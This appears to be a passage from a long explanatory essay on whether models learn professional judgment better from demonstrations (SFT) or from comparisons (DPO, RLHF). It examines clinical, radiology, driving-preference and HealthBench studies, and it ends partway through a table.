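The researchers used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained each with SFT on right answers, then trained the best SFT version further with DPO, which paired each right answer with a wrong one. A journal version, *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025), reports four of the five tasks:

- deciding whether a patient has a urinary infection, which by the study's rule requires both white blood cells in the urine and symptoms
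- answering medical licensing exam questions without seeing the multiple-choice options
- summarising a hospital discharge note in two or three sentences
- triaging patients' messages to Stanford clinics, by deciding whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply and whether the message is urgent

For the first and last of these, the measure is F1. If precision $P$ is the share of flagged cases that the model was right to flag, and recall $R$ (which doctors call sensitivity) is the share of real cases that it flagged, then

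$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that flags 50 messages as urgent, 40 of them correctly, and misses another 40 urgent messages has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.62.

| Task | Llama 3, untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Mistral, untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Exam questions (correct) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
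| Summaries (out of 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Triage: who replies (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Triage: urgency (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

(The journal's abstract gives Mistral's SFT score for who replies as 0.52, not 0.58.)

SFT was enough for the urinary infection task. DPO brought a further significant gain on the exam questions, the summaries and the choice of who replies. On urgency, it did so only for Llama 3. The fifth task, which the journal version omits, was to identify the cause of low blood sodium from three laboratory values. Neither model learned this with SFT or DPO, and the best F1 was 0.27.

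Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word association, which is enough to learn a clear rule, while DPO's contrast between right and wrong answers helps a model recognise more complex patterns.

### One physician's triage

Triage comes closest of these tasks to testing unstated professional judgment, and Savage and colleagues describe its criteria as "abstract, nonexplicit". But the physician who labelled the messages, a co-author, followed written criteria. The researchers also excluded messages that were ambiguous or needed no reply, which cut the set from 2,400 to 1,800 and probably removed many of the cases where judgment matters most.

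The labels also reflect one person's standard. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tested SFT, DPO and other methods for drafting replies to patients and concluded that models need to adapt to individual clinicians.

The wrong answers in this task added no information because each decision had only two possible labels. Once the physician had marked a message for a physician, "medical assistant" was automatically wrong. SFT and DPO therefore had the same information about the physician's judgment, and any difference in their results must come from how training used it.

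The preprint's figures suggest what changed. After SFT, Llama 3 sent only 34% of the messages that needed a physician to one, but it was right about 99% of those that didn't. After DPO the figures were 80% and 84%. The model may have become better at telling the messages apart, or just readier to call a physician. Signal detection theory separates the two by calculating

$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) + z(\text{specificity})$$

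where specificity is the share of negative cases that the model gets right and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates the two kinds of message better. For Llama 3 it was about 1.9 after SFT and 1.8 after DPO, so the jump in F1 from 0.58 to 0.74 could come entirely from a greater readiness to call a physician. Mistral does seem to have improved, since its $d'$ rose from about 1.0 to 1.6.

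The urgency scores are misleading in another way, because F1 can rise when a model misses more urgent messages. After DPO, Llama 3's F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.91, but it caught only 63% of urgent messages, down from 76%. With a recall of 0.63, the F1 for urgent messages can't exceed 0.77 even if every message it flags is urgent, so the reported score must give a lot of weight to non-urgent messages. Mistral caught more urgent messages after DPO (76%, up from 64%), but its F1 fell slightly. A clinic that worries most about missed emergencies might prefer Llama 3 before DPO and Mistral after it, the reverse of the F1 rankings.

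### The same answers plus a wrong one

In all these tasks, SFT and DPO used the same right answers, and DPO added a wrong answer to each. No expert chose between two attempts at the work. For the exam questions, the wrong answer was a random incorrect option from the original test. For the summaries, GPT-4 wrote the preferred version and the weaker Llama 2 wrote the rejected one. GPT-4 also graded the results, so the scores may partly measure how much a summary resembles GPT-4's own.

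The study therefore tests whether adding contrast to demonstrations helps. It can't show whether an expert's choices could replace demonstrations, because the DPO models had learned from the demonstrations too.

The DPO models also had a second round of training. The researchers stopped each run when its validation error levelled off, so more SFT might not have helped, but they don't report a model that continued with SFT. They may also have tuned DPO more thoroughly, because they tried four learning rates for SFT but up to 12 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for DPO.

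Many papers that compare SFT with DPO have this problem, for practical reasons. A hospital or company usually has a collection of finished work, and the easiest way to get rejected answers is to generate them with a model or draw them at random from that collection. Developers usually run DPO after SFT, so the papers compare demonstrations alone with the same demonstrations with rejected answers added.

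Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, ran the missing control on general instructions. Starting from a model already trained with SFT, they trained one copy with DPO on high-quality preferred answers paired with new answers from the model itself, and another with more SFT on the same preferred answers. On a test of conversational quality, the starting model scored 12.7, the DPO copy 37.6 and the copy with more SFT 35.8. Without the SFT copy for comparison, the full gain of 24.9 points would appear to come from DPO, although more SFT alone produced a gain of 23.1.

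Pan and colleagues also explain why the two come out so close. Each DPO update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, with a weight of about $\beta/2$ as long as $\beta$ is small. If the rejected answers are random samples from the model itself, the downward pushes cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers must still add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

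That leaves the SFT update on the preferred answers, plus a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model. This approximation doesn't cover rejected answers from other sources, such as those in the clinical study. DITTO's clear lead over SFT on students' texts suggests that the approximation can also fail when a model trains on only a few demonstrations.

The preferred answers mattered more than the rejected ones in other tests too. When Pan and colleagues kept the best answers as the preferred ones and varied the rejected ones, scores on the same test stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. When they kept the worst answers as the rejected ones and improved the preferred ones, scores rose from 25.8 to 36.5.

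A few questions help in reading any study that says DPO beat SFT:

- Who wrote the preferred answers, and did the SFT model train on the same ones?
- Did an expert compare the two answers, or did the researchers simply label one as worse?
- Does the rejected answer add any information, or does it follow from the right one?
- Did DPO start from the SFT model, and if so, did another copy get the same amount of extra SFT?
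- Do the preferred and rejected answers differ in wording or length as well as in substance?
- Who scored the results, and does the score count the mistakes that matter most?

### Radiologists' reports as winners

*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh et al., 2025) applied DPO to X-ray report writing without any expert comparisons. It used the radiologist's own report as the preferred answer and a random report from the same collection, normally about a different X-ray, as the rejected one. A radiologist with 15 years of experience then compared the results of SFT alone with those of SFT followed by DPO on 100 cases. The radiologist preferred the DPO version in 33 cases, the SFT version in 7, and neither in the other 60.

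A random report is usually well written but wrong for the image, so these pairs may have taught the model to rely less on stock phrases and more on the X-ray. As the researchers say, the method gets more out of demonstrations that hospitals already have, but they don't report a version with extra SFT. More detail also isn't always better, since one report they present as an improvement describes the fluid on the right side of the chest as both "large" and "small to moderate".

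A more common method uses the radiologist's report as the winner and the model's own as the loser. As with DITTO, the two then differ in the expert's habits as well as in substance. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate habits from substance in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the model's report to contain the radiologist's findings in the model's wording, and used this version as the winner. Their full method, which also included other changes, raised the F1 for 14 kinds of finding from 0.627 after SFT to 0.654. When they used the radiologists' original reports as winners instead, the model's wording came slightly closer to the radiologists', but its clinical accuracy was lower.

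*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in medical models that work with images. It argues that when reference answers serve as the preferred answers, DPO "learns to reward style instead" of medical correctness. Rewarding style is the purpose of training a model to imitate a novelist, but in radiology it matters much more whether the model detects findings such as fluid.

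Another way to avoid the difference in wording is to have the model write both reports in each pair. *μ²Tokenizer* (2025) does this for CT scans, using an automatic score to rank the model's reports by how well they match the radiologist's. All the information the pairs contain about the radiologist's judgment comes from a demonstration, the radiologist's written report, even though the pairs have the form of comparative feedback.

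These distinctions are easy to lose in summaries of the field. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that preference optimization improves radiology reports compared with "SFT alone", but they don't say where the preferred reports came from when they discuss the result.

*Actionable Feedback* (2026) trained models only on demonstrations, using SFT on hospital-stay summaries that simulated clinicians had edited. The models' summaries became less faithful to the patients' earlier notes, possibly because some edits added facts that weren't in those notes. Filtering the edits before training largely prevented this.

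### Traditional Chinese medicine without practitioners

In *RACE-Align* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), no practitioner wrote or chose the training answers. The researchers took 5,000 questions about traditional Chinese medicine and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the preferred answers, with reasoning and information from web searches. Another model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the rejected ones without the searches. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, using 4,900 of the pairs. Five volunteers with a background in the field rated the results on a scale of 1 to 5:

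| Training | Accuracy | Use of traditional Chinese medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| DPO on the pairs | 3.8 | 4.5 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that preferred answers alone aren't enough to teach a model the field's reasoning. But SFT accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning, and DPO used the SFT model as its reference, so the design has the same limits as the other clinical studies. Both trained models also reasoned more like practitioners but were less factually accurate than the untrained model.

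### Simulated patients and real choices

*Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) used experts' choices between replies to help train a model to play a patient with depression, so that new counsellors could practise. The model first learned by SFT from 3,042 real conversations, many of them from online forums. It then trained with DPO on 1,933 pairs of its own replies. The preferred reply followed a description of the patient, and the rejected one followed a version with 30% of the details changed. Finally, counsellors and senior psychology students talked to the model and chose between two replies at each turn, producing 250 pairs for a second round of DPO.

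The researchers changed the descriptions in the second stage because two replies to the same description were usually too similar for either to be clearly better. In the third stage, the experts still had a clear preference in 82% of cases, so their choices probably reflected something the model hadn't yet learned.

Fifteen experts rated the finished model above two systems based on GPT-4o, although some differences weren't statistically significant. Liu and colleagues didn't test the model without the third stage, so the benefit of the 250 choices is unknown. They left out this test because expert ratings were expensive and automatic ratings didn't reflect the differences that experts noticed.

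Still, the division of labour made sense. The demonstrations came from people in distress. Counsellors may never have had depression and might write an unconvincing patient, but like the art critics Sadler mentions, they can judge what they might not be able to produce.

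## Doctors and drivers who prefer something other than what they do

People can fall short of their own standards even in things they do every day, and a model that copies them will fall short too. Driving and doctors' written advice are examples.

### Fifteen students in the passenger seat

Developers of self-driving cars have often trained them on recordings of people driving, assuming that passengers want a car that drives the way they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator.

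In the first session, each student drove a simulated 9.6-mile route with a steering wheel and pedals, and was told to drive as they would on real roads. In a later session, they were passengers while the car drove parts of the route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was theirs, and disguised it by changing the scenery, shuffling the order and smoothing out wobbles in the steering.

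After trying all four styles on a stretch of road, the students rated each one on seven-point scales, including how much they would like it for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. They didn't choose between pairs, but they had all four styles to compare. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score, based on measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

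On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four stretches. Most believed they were choosing their own style. On each stretch, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own. The defensiveness scores show the same pattern:

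| Styles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The one they thought was theirs and the one they preferred | 0.86 |
| The one they thought was theirs and the one that was | 0.40 |

One student, watching a replay of their own driving, said that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

A developer couldn't correct the recordings just by making the car a little more careful than its owner. The difference between the students' own driving and the style they preferred was statistically significant on only two of the four stretches. On another, where a slow car forced a lane change, the students drove more defensively on average than their preferred style.

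The evidence is limited. The simulator didn't move, and the students could choose among only four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The main test also treated about 60 preferences from 15 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The recordings show how the students normally drive, not how they think a car should drive them, so they weren't quite demonstrations either. Basu and colleagues suspect that people might not be able to demonstrate the style they want, but they didn't ask anyone to try. It could well be difficult, since students who believe they already drive that way have no reason to drive differently.

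Habit is only part of the explanation. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control, so someone may be content with their own driving and still want another driver to be more cautious. Similarly, a doctor may trust their own judgment about when to leave out a warning but want a model to include it.

### Later driving studies

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a more realistic simulator that moved. Ten of the 42 participants had to stop because of motion sickness. The other 32 experienced four driving styles on rural roads, including an imitation of their own. They tended to prefer a more passive style, and the researchers found no support for the idea that people prefer to be driven as they drive.

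In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front. Drivers generally chose a larger gap than they kept when driving manually, though this depended on their driving style.

Encyclopedia.pub describes a study in which people instead preferred their own driving style. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that drove as they did. If the preference for caution comes partly from distrust, it may fade as passengers get used to the technology. Earlier recordings of people's driving would then become a better guide to what they want, while their earlier choices between driving styles would become less useful.

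None of these studies tested whether passengers preferred a car trained on recordings of driving or one trained on people's choices. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu went on to develop methods that learn from choices between pairs of trajectories, because people's driving is a misleading guide to their preferences. Basu acknowledges that a simple choice is far less informative than a demonstration, and so also asked people why they preferred one trajectory. In simulations and user studies, the system learned people's preferences more accurately from choices with reasons than from choices alone. Like the surgeons, people could explain some preferences when asked that their actions didn't reliably show.

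### Better at editing than writing

In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations made with 262 doctors from 60 countries. The model being tested has to give the best possible reply to the user's last message. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), doctors wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, such as facts to include or jargon to avoid. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets.

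If criterion $i$ is worth $p_i$ points, and $m_i$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{p_i>0} p_i}$$

Some criteria describe mistakes and have negative points. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old's fever. A reply earns 8 points for listing the symptoms that need emergency care, 5 for asking whether the child is alert and drinking, 5 for explaining the dose of paracetamol and 2 for plain language, and loses 8 for recommending aspirin. A reply that loses no points and earns all the positive ones except the 5 for asking about the child scores 15/20, or 75%.

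OpenAI also had doctors write replies, some unaided and some starting from a model's replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve on the replies of models from September 2024, while the replies they wrote unaided scored lowest of all. By April 2025, unedited replies from two newer models, o3 and GPT-4.1, outscored the doctors' replies.

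The 2024 result is good evidence that people can recognise better work than they produce. The models' replies were already better than what the doctors wrote alone, at least by the doctors' own criteria, yet the doctors could still see how to improve them. The doctors evidently had a standard that their unaided replies didn't meet, and a model trained only on those replies would have learned the same shortcomings.

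Lack of practice is one likely reason. OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot. Many of the people who taught a robot arm by keyboard also lacked practice.

Choosing can help even when the expert writes better than the model. Suppose the quality of a model's replies follows a bell curve, and the doctor's own replies are on average half a standard deviation better. If the doctor picks the best of ten model replies without error, that reply will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the model's average. If the doctor's impressions have a correlation of only 0.6 with true quality, the figure is

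$$0.6 \times 1.54 \approx 0.92$$

This is still better than what the doctor would have written, though coverage matters here too.

### Unlimited time

A natural objection is that a hurried reply isn't a doctor's best work. OpenAI's next benchmark, HealthBench Professional, partly answers this, because the doctors had unlimited time and access to the internet. It came out in April 2026 and covers tasks that clinicians themselves bring to a chatbot, such as documentation and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

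| Who wrote the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search medical sources | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

About a third of the conversations came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have helped the human side, if anything. But OpenAI built the test and used it to evaluate its own models.

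*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a June 2026 comparison that did not rely on a rubric score. Doctors again wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors then reviewed 3,500 replies by doctors and models. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the doctors' for accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helping with health decisions. It also found that the model missed warning signs and failed to ask for needed context less often than the doctors did.

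By mid-2026, doctors were rating other doctors' written replies below a free chatbot's. On these measures, training that chatbot to imitate the average doctor's reply would make it worse. The averages don't show whether the best doctors' replies would still be worth imitating, as the best support agents' chats were. The doctors also had unlimited time, but they may not have used it, or may not have spent it on what the panel would value.

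Doctors still have a lot to contribute as judges. OpenAI says doctors have reviewed more than 700,000 model replies, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and other evaluation criteria. This is a good reason to ask experts to judge replies rather than write them, but it isn't evidence that choices without explanations convey tacit judgment, because the doctors are putting their standards into words.

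### What a score can leave out

The doctors' low scores might also mean that the rubrics missed what was good about their replies. In the fever example, a doctor might ask, in plain words, only whether the child is alert and drinking, and give the rest of the advice once the parent answers. That first reply scores 7/20, or 35%. Like the tutor who asks for 6 times 9, the doctor is first finding out what is wrong, but the rubric grades only that one reply.

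*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used five language models to look for flaws in the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, which have only 1,135 criteria for 525 conversations, or about two each. By majority vote, the models flagged 56% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and 89% of the conversations as lacking a criterion that the request implied. But the models often gave different answers about which criteria were flawed, and no doctor checked the results.

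There is firmer evidence that bundling several requirements into one criterion affects scores. Suppose a reply gets 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. A reply that mentions only one gets all 6, but it would get only 2 if each sign were a separate criterion worth 2 points. If the criterion instead requires all three signs, a reply that mentions two gets nothing. When Dixit and Hosseini split up all such criteria, the scores of six models fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points with one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 with another, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

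The doctors' replies were not regraded. The doctors scored only 4.4 points below GPT-5.4, so how the criteria were written might explain a good part of that gap. It is unlikely to explain the 15.3-point gap between the doctors and ChatGPT for Clinicians.

Replies with high scores can also contain mistakes. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which covers both HealthBench benchmarks and a third one, finds that when an error changes a fact, rubrics work best if a criterion directly addresses that fact. A fluent reply can therefore meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous error that nobody thought to list. An experienced doctor might notice it, which is a reason to get a doctor's overall verdict as well as a score.

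The June 2026 comparison had such verdicts, but Patel argues in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that it most likely measured communication rather than clinical reasoning. That seems too dismissive, since the panel also counted missed warning signs. Still, the doctors were judging text, so they couldn't see whether a patient followed the advice or got better.

Doctors also disagree when they grade replies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 doctors about whether a reply met a criterion, and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual doctors, such as how harshly they grade, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so switching from grading replies to choosing between them would gain little by removing such differences.

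Most of the variation was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good or bad replies and split over borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, because the same verdicts were used to measure both quality and disagreement. As models improve, more pairs will probably contain two good replies, and doctors' choices between them may become less consistent.

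### Real doctors' replies as the wrong answers

Doctors' everyday replies can fall much further short of their best. On one online health service, a patient asked why a ruptured eardrum still hurt after it had healed. The doctor replied that an eardrum heals like cut skin, but didn't explain the pain. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, say that doctors on such platforms often reply very briefly and without warmth.

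Doctors sometimes have little choice about what they do. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese online consultations, notes that the platform JD Health strictly limits the length of each message from a doctor. A model trained on these messages would learn to write briefly without learning that the platform required it.

Tsai and Chen had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 50,000 exchanges so that the patient sounded afraid, anxious, embarrassed, frustrated or distrustful, and the doctor's reply soothed the patient while keeping its medical content. They then trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, either with SFT on the gentler replies or with DPO, using the gentler replies as preferred answers and the doctors' brief originals as rejected ones. No patient or doctor chose between the two, so the preference was the researchers' own.

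A language model built to recognise emotion scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the results were. The researchers also measured how many words they shared with the original doctors' replies, as a rough sign of medical content:

| Version | Emotional support (0 to 1) | Word overlap with doctors' replies (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.54 | 12.8 |
| Untrained, with a prompt asking for emotional support | 0.64 | 12.3 |
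| SFT on the gentler replies | 0.64 | 27.3 |
| DPO, gentler replies preferred to the originals | 0.67 | 23.8 |

DPO produced the most comforting replies, but its lead was small, and a prompt alone did as well as SFT. A written instruction was therefore enough to produce most of this kindness, without training on examples or comparisons.

DPO did worse than SFT on word overlap. Tsai and Chen suggest this may be because both replies in a pair contained much the same medical knowledge. The replies differed mostly in warmth, so DPO strengthened that, while SFT copied the whole reply, including its medical content. Word overlap is a crude measure, but one of the printed examples shows the same problem. A frightened patient describes burning and tingling feet and asks whether the nerves are damaged. The SFT model raises a possible nerve problem and suggests a neurologist, a scan and two drugs.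 The DPO model offers sympathy, an appointment and unspecified treatments, and tells the patient not to worry.

People comparing replies may choose the more pleasing one over the more helpful one. A frightened patient might well prefer the kinder reply, even if a doctor would notice that it doesn't answer the question. Similarly, passengers in a simulator can tell whether a ride feels safe, but not how often that style of driving would lead to a crash.

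## General assistants trained on written answers, then on rankings

Most of the clinical and writing studies used methods borrowed from general assistants, whose developers had decided early to train on demonstrations first and then on comparisons. Three reports from 2022 and 2023 describe how this worked and give conflicting accounts of where an assistant's good behaviour comes from.

### Forty contractors

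*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote replies to roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model replies to each of 33,000 prompts. If there were no ties, ranking $K$ replies gave $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs and the full set yielded at least about 200,000. OpenAI used these pairs to fit a reward model for reinforcement learning.

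The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences does more for helpfulness than making a model 100 times larger. But the small model had learned from demonstrations as well as rankings, so only the first comparison shows what the rankings added.

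Even that figure doesn't compare the two kinds of data fairly. The contractors wrote 89% of the demonstration prompts themselves, while 80% of the ranking prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did the test prompts. Half of the demonstrations for the contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, perhaps a dozen words, which leaves little room to convey a professional norm. The final stage of training also used about 12 times as much computing power as SFT.

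The contractors also worked from written instructions, which changed during the project, and could ask the researchers about edge cases in a chat room. For the final evaluation, the instructions defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" at length and explained how to trade one off against another. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". They had to answer that question by a standard the instructions don't spell out, but nobody measured how many choices depended on it.

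Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of choices. Reward models trained on the choices of four groups of contractors predicted 72.4% of those groups' choices and 69.6% of a fifth group's. The contractors evidently shared a standard, but they would have shared one even if they had only been following the same instructions.

### A thousand chosen answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, left out comparisons altogether. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on just 1,000 demonstrations. Of these, 750 came from the websites Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves, in a uniform tone. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other assistants of April 2023:

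| Assistant | LIMA's reply was as good or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences | 65% |

LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 demonstrations. To explain these results, Zhou and colleagues propose that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training on text, and that later training mainly teaches it which style or format to use. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. If they are right, a tutor's demonstrations may only have to show the model which of the many ways of replying it already knows is the right one, rather than contain the tutor's whole judgment.

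The percentages in the table include ties, so GPT-4's reply was better 57% of the time. The assistants were also built on different models, so LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 can't show that demonstrations beat comparisons.

LIMA also relied on comparative judgment, as its demonstrations were good partly because other people had already chosen them. The researchers took only the top answer to each Stack Exchange question, and only if it had a score of at least 10 from users' votes. They picked the Reddit stories by hand from the most upvoted. In a separate test, a smaller model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers.

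LIMA did less well at deciding when a rule applies. Only 13 of its training prompts were harmful or malicious, each paired with a full or partial refusal. It replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a model can learn how to refuse from a few examples more easily than it can learn when to refuse.

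### Varied writers

*Llama 2* (2023), by contrast, reports that Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for its next assistant at 27,540, after finding that a few thousand good ones worked better than millions from outside sources. The researchers then examined 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's replies were often as good as the annotators'. They moved most of the effort to comparisons and collected more than 1.4 million, in weekly batches that used the latest versions of the model.

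Many of the researchers had expected to prefer demonstrations, because each one contains more information, but the report gives two reasons they changed their minds. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a model trained on their replies learns the bad ones along with the good. Such a model also can't learn to write better than the best annotators, whereas people can judge work that is better than their own, as Sadler's art critics do.

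The first reason matters most for tacit judgment, because it suggests that people share a standard that their own writing obscures. But *Llama 2* says only that annotators are "arguably" more consistent when comparing, and gives no figures for how much their writing varied or whether the same people agreed more when they compared. The reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of choices when annotators had called one reply significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. People also agreed more when the replies were clearly different. Comparisons may therefore be consistent mainly when the choice is easy.

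These weren't bare comparisons, either. Annotators worked from written criteria and marked how much better the winner was, on a four-point scale. The reward model's loss for a pair included this as a margin $m$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

If the two rewards differ by 1 and $m$ is 0, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator called the winner significantly better and $m$ is, for example, 1, the loss is 0.69, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Zhao and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show the size of a preference, and the margin supplies some of that information.

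| | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Main source of good behaviour, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 13,000 | rankings for 33,000 prompts | training on human preferences |
| LIMA | 1,000 | none | the original training on text |
| Llama 2 | 27,540 | 1.4 million | people judging what the model writes |

These three conclusions could all be partly right, because no study had the same people spend equal time writing replies and choosing between them, then trained a model on each set of data. InstructGPT and Llama 2 were trained on demonstrations before comparisons, which presents the same difficulty as the clinical studies of SFT and DPO. Most of the people were contractors and forum users answering all sorts of questions, and those who made comparisons were given written guidelines. Any unstated norms they shared were those of sensible adults rather than of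 a particular profession.

### Why it can help to learn a reward first

DPO made a separate reward model unnecessary, yet developers of the strongest assistants have usually kept one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why it should help. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the choices it learned from, and the replies the language model then generates add none. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, training with or without a separate reward model leads to the same result.

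In their experiments, using a reward model worked better than training on the choices directly. All the models started from the same SFT model and learned to summarise Reddit posts from the same choices. One trained directly on the choices with DPO. For another, a reward model first learned from the choices. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and DPO used the summaries with the highest and lowest reward scores as a pair. This second approach also improved a model that had already trained on the choices directly.

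Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results, though more summaries should have helped more if they worked just by making the problem easier to compute. The results best supported the explanation that judging is often simpler than writing. Checking a path through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A simple judge takes fewer examples to learn, and training then only has to search among ways of writing that such a judge would rate highly. In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size.

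How far this applies to professional judgment depends on how easily a judge can tell whether a reply meets the standard. A judge can easily check whether a tutor's reply contains the number 56, but may find it as hard as the tutor does to decide whether a particular pupil, after four failures, should now be told the answer.

The argument also doesn't favour choices over demonstrations. Both routes in the experiment used choices, and the same reasoning is the classic argument for inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations.

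### Rewards that a program can check

In much of the recent research on reinforcement learning, a program checks whether the model's answer is right and assigns a reward of 1 or 0, without using human preferences. These studies can show what a training method does, but not what an expert's choices convey.

The best-known claim comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested them with changed rules or images. Models trained with reinforcement learning adapted to the changes, while models trained only with SFT tended to keep applying the rules they had seen. The reinforcement learning still started from an SFT model, because the answers were formatted too inconsistently without SFT.

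Later work has made the claim much less general. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 20,000 mathematics solutions, written by another model and checked for correct answers. After one pass through the data, the models were better at mathematics but only slightly better at other subjects, and worse at some. After eight passes, most scores in those other subjects were higher than before training. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Researchers who train too briefly may therefore wrongly attribute poor results to the demonstrations.

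The content of the demonstrations mattered even more. These are the scores of one model, Qwen3-14B, after different kinds of SFT:

| Demonstrations | Science questions | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, with the full reasoning | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
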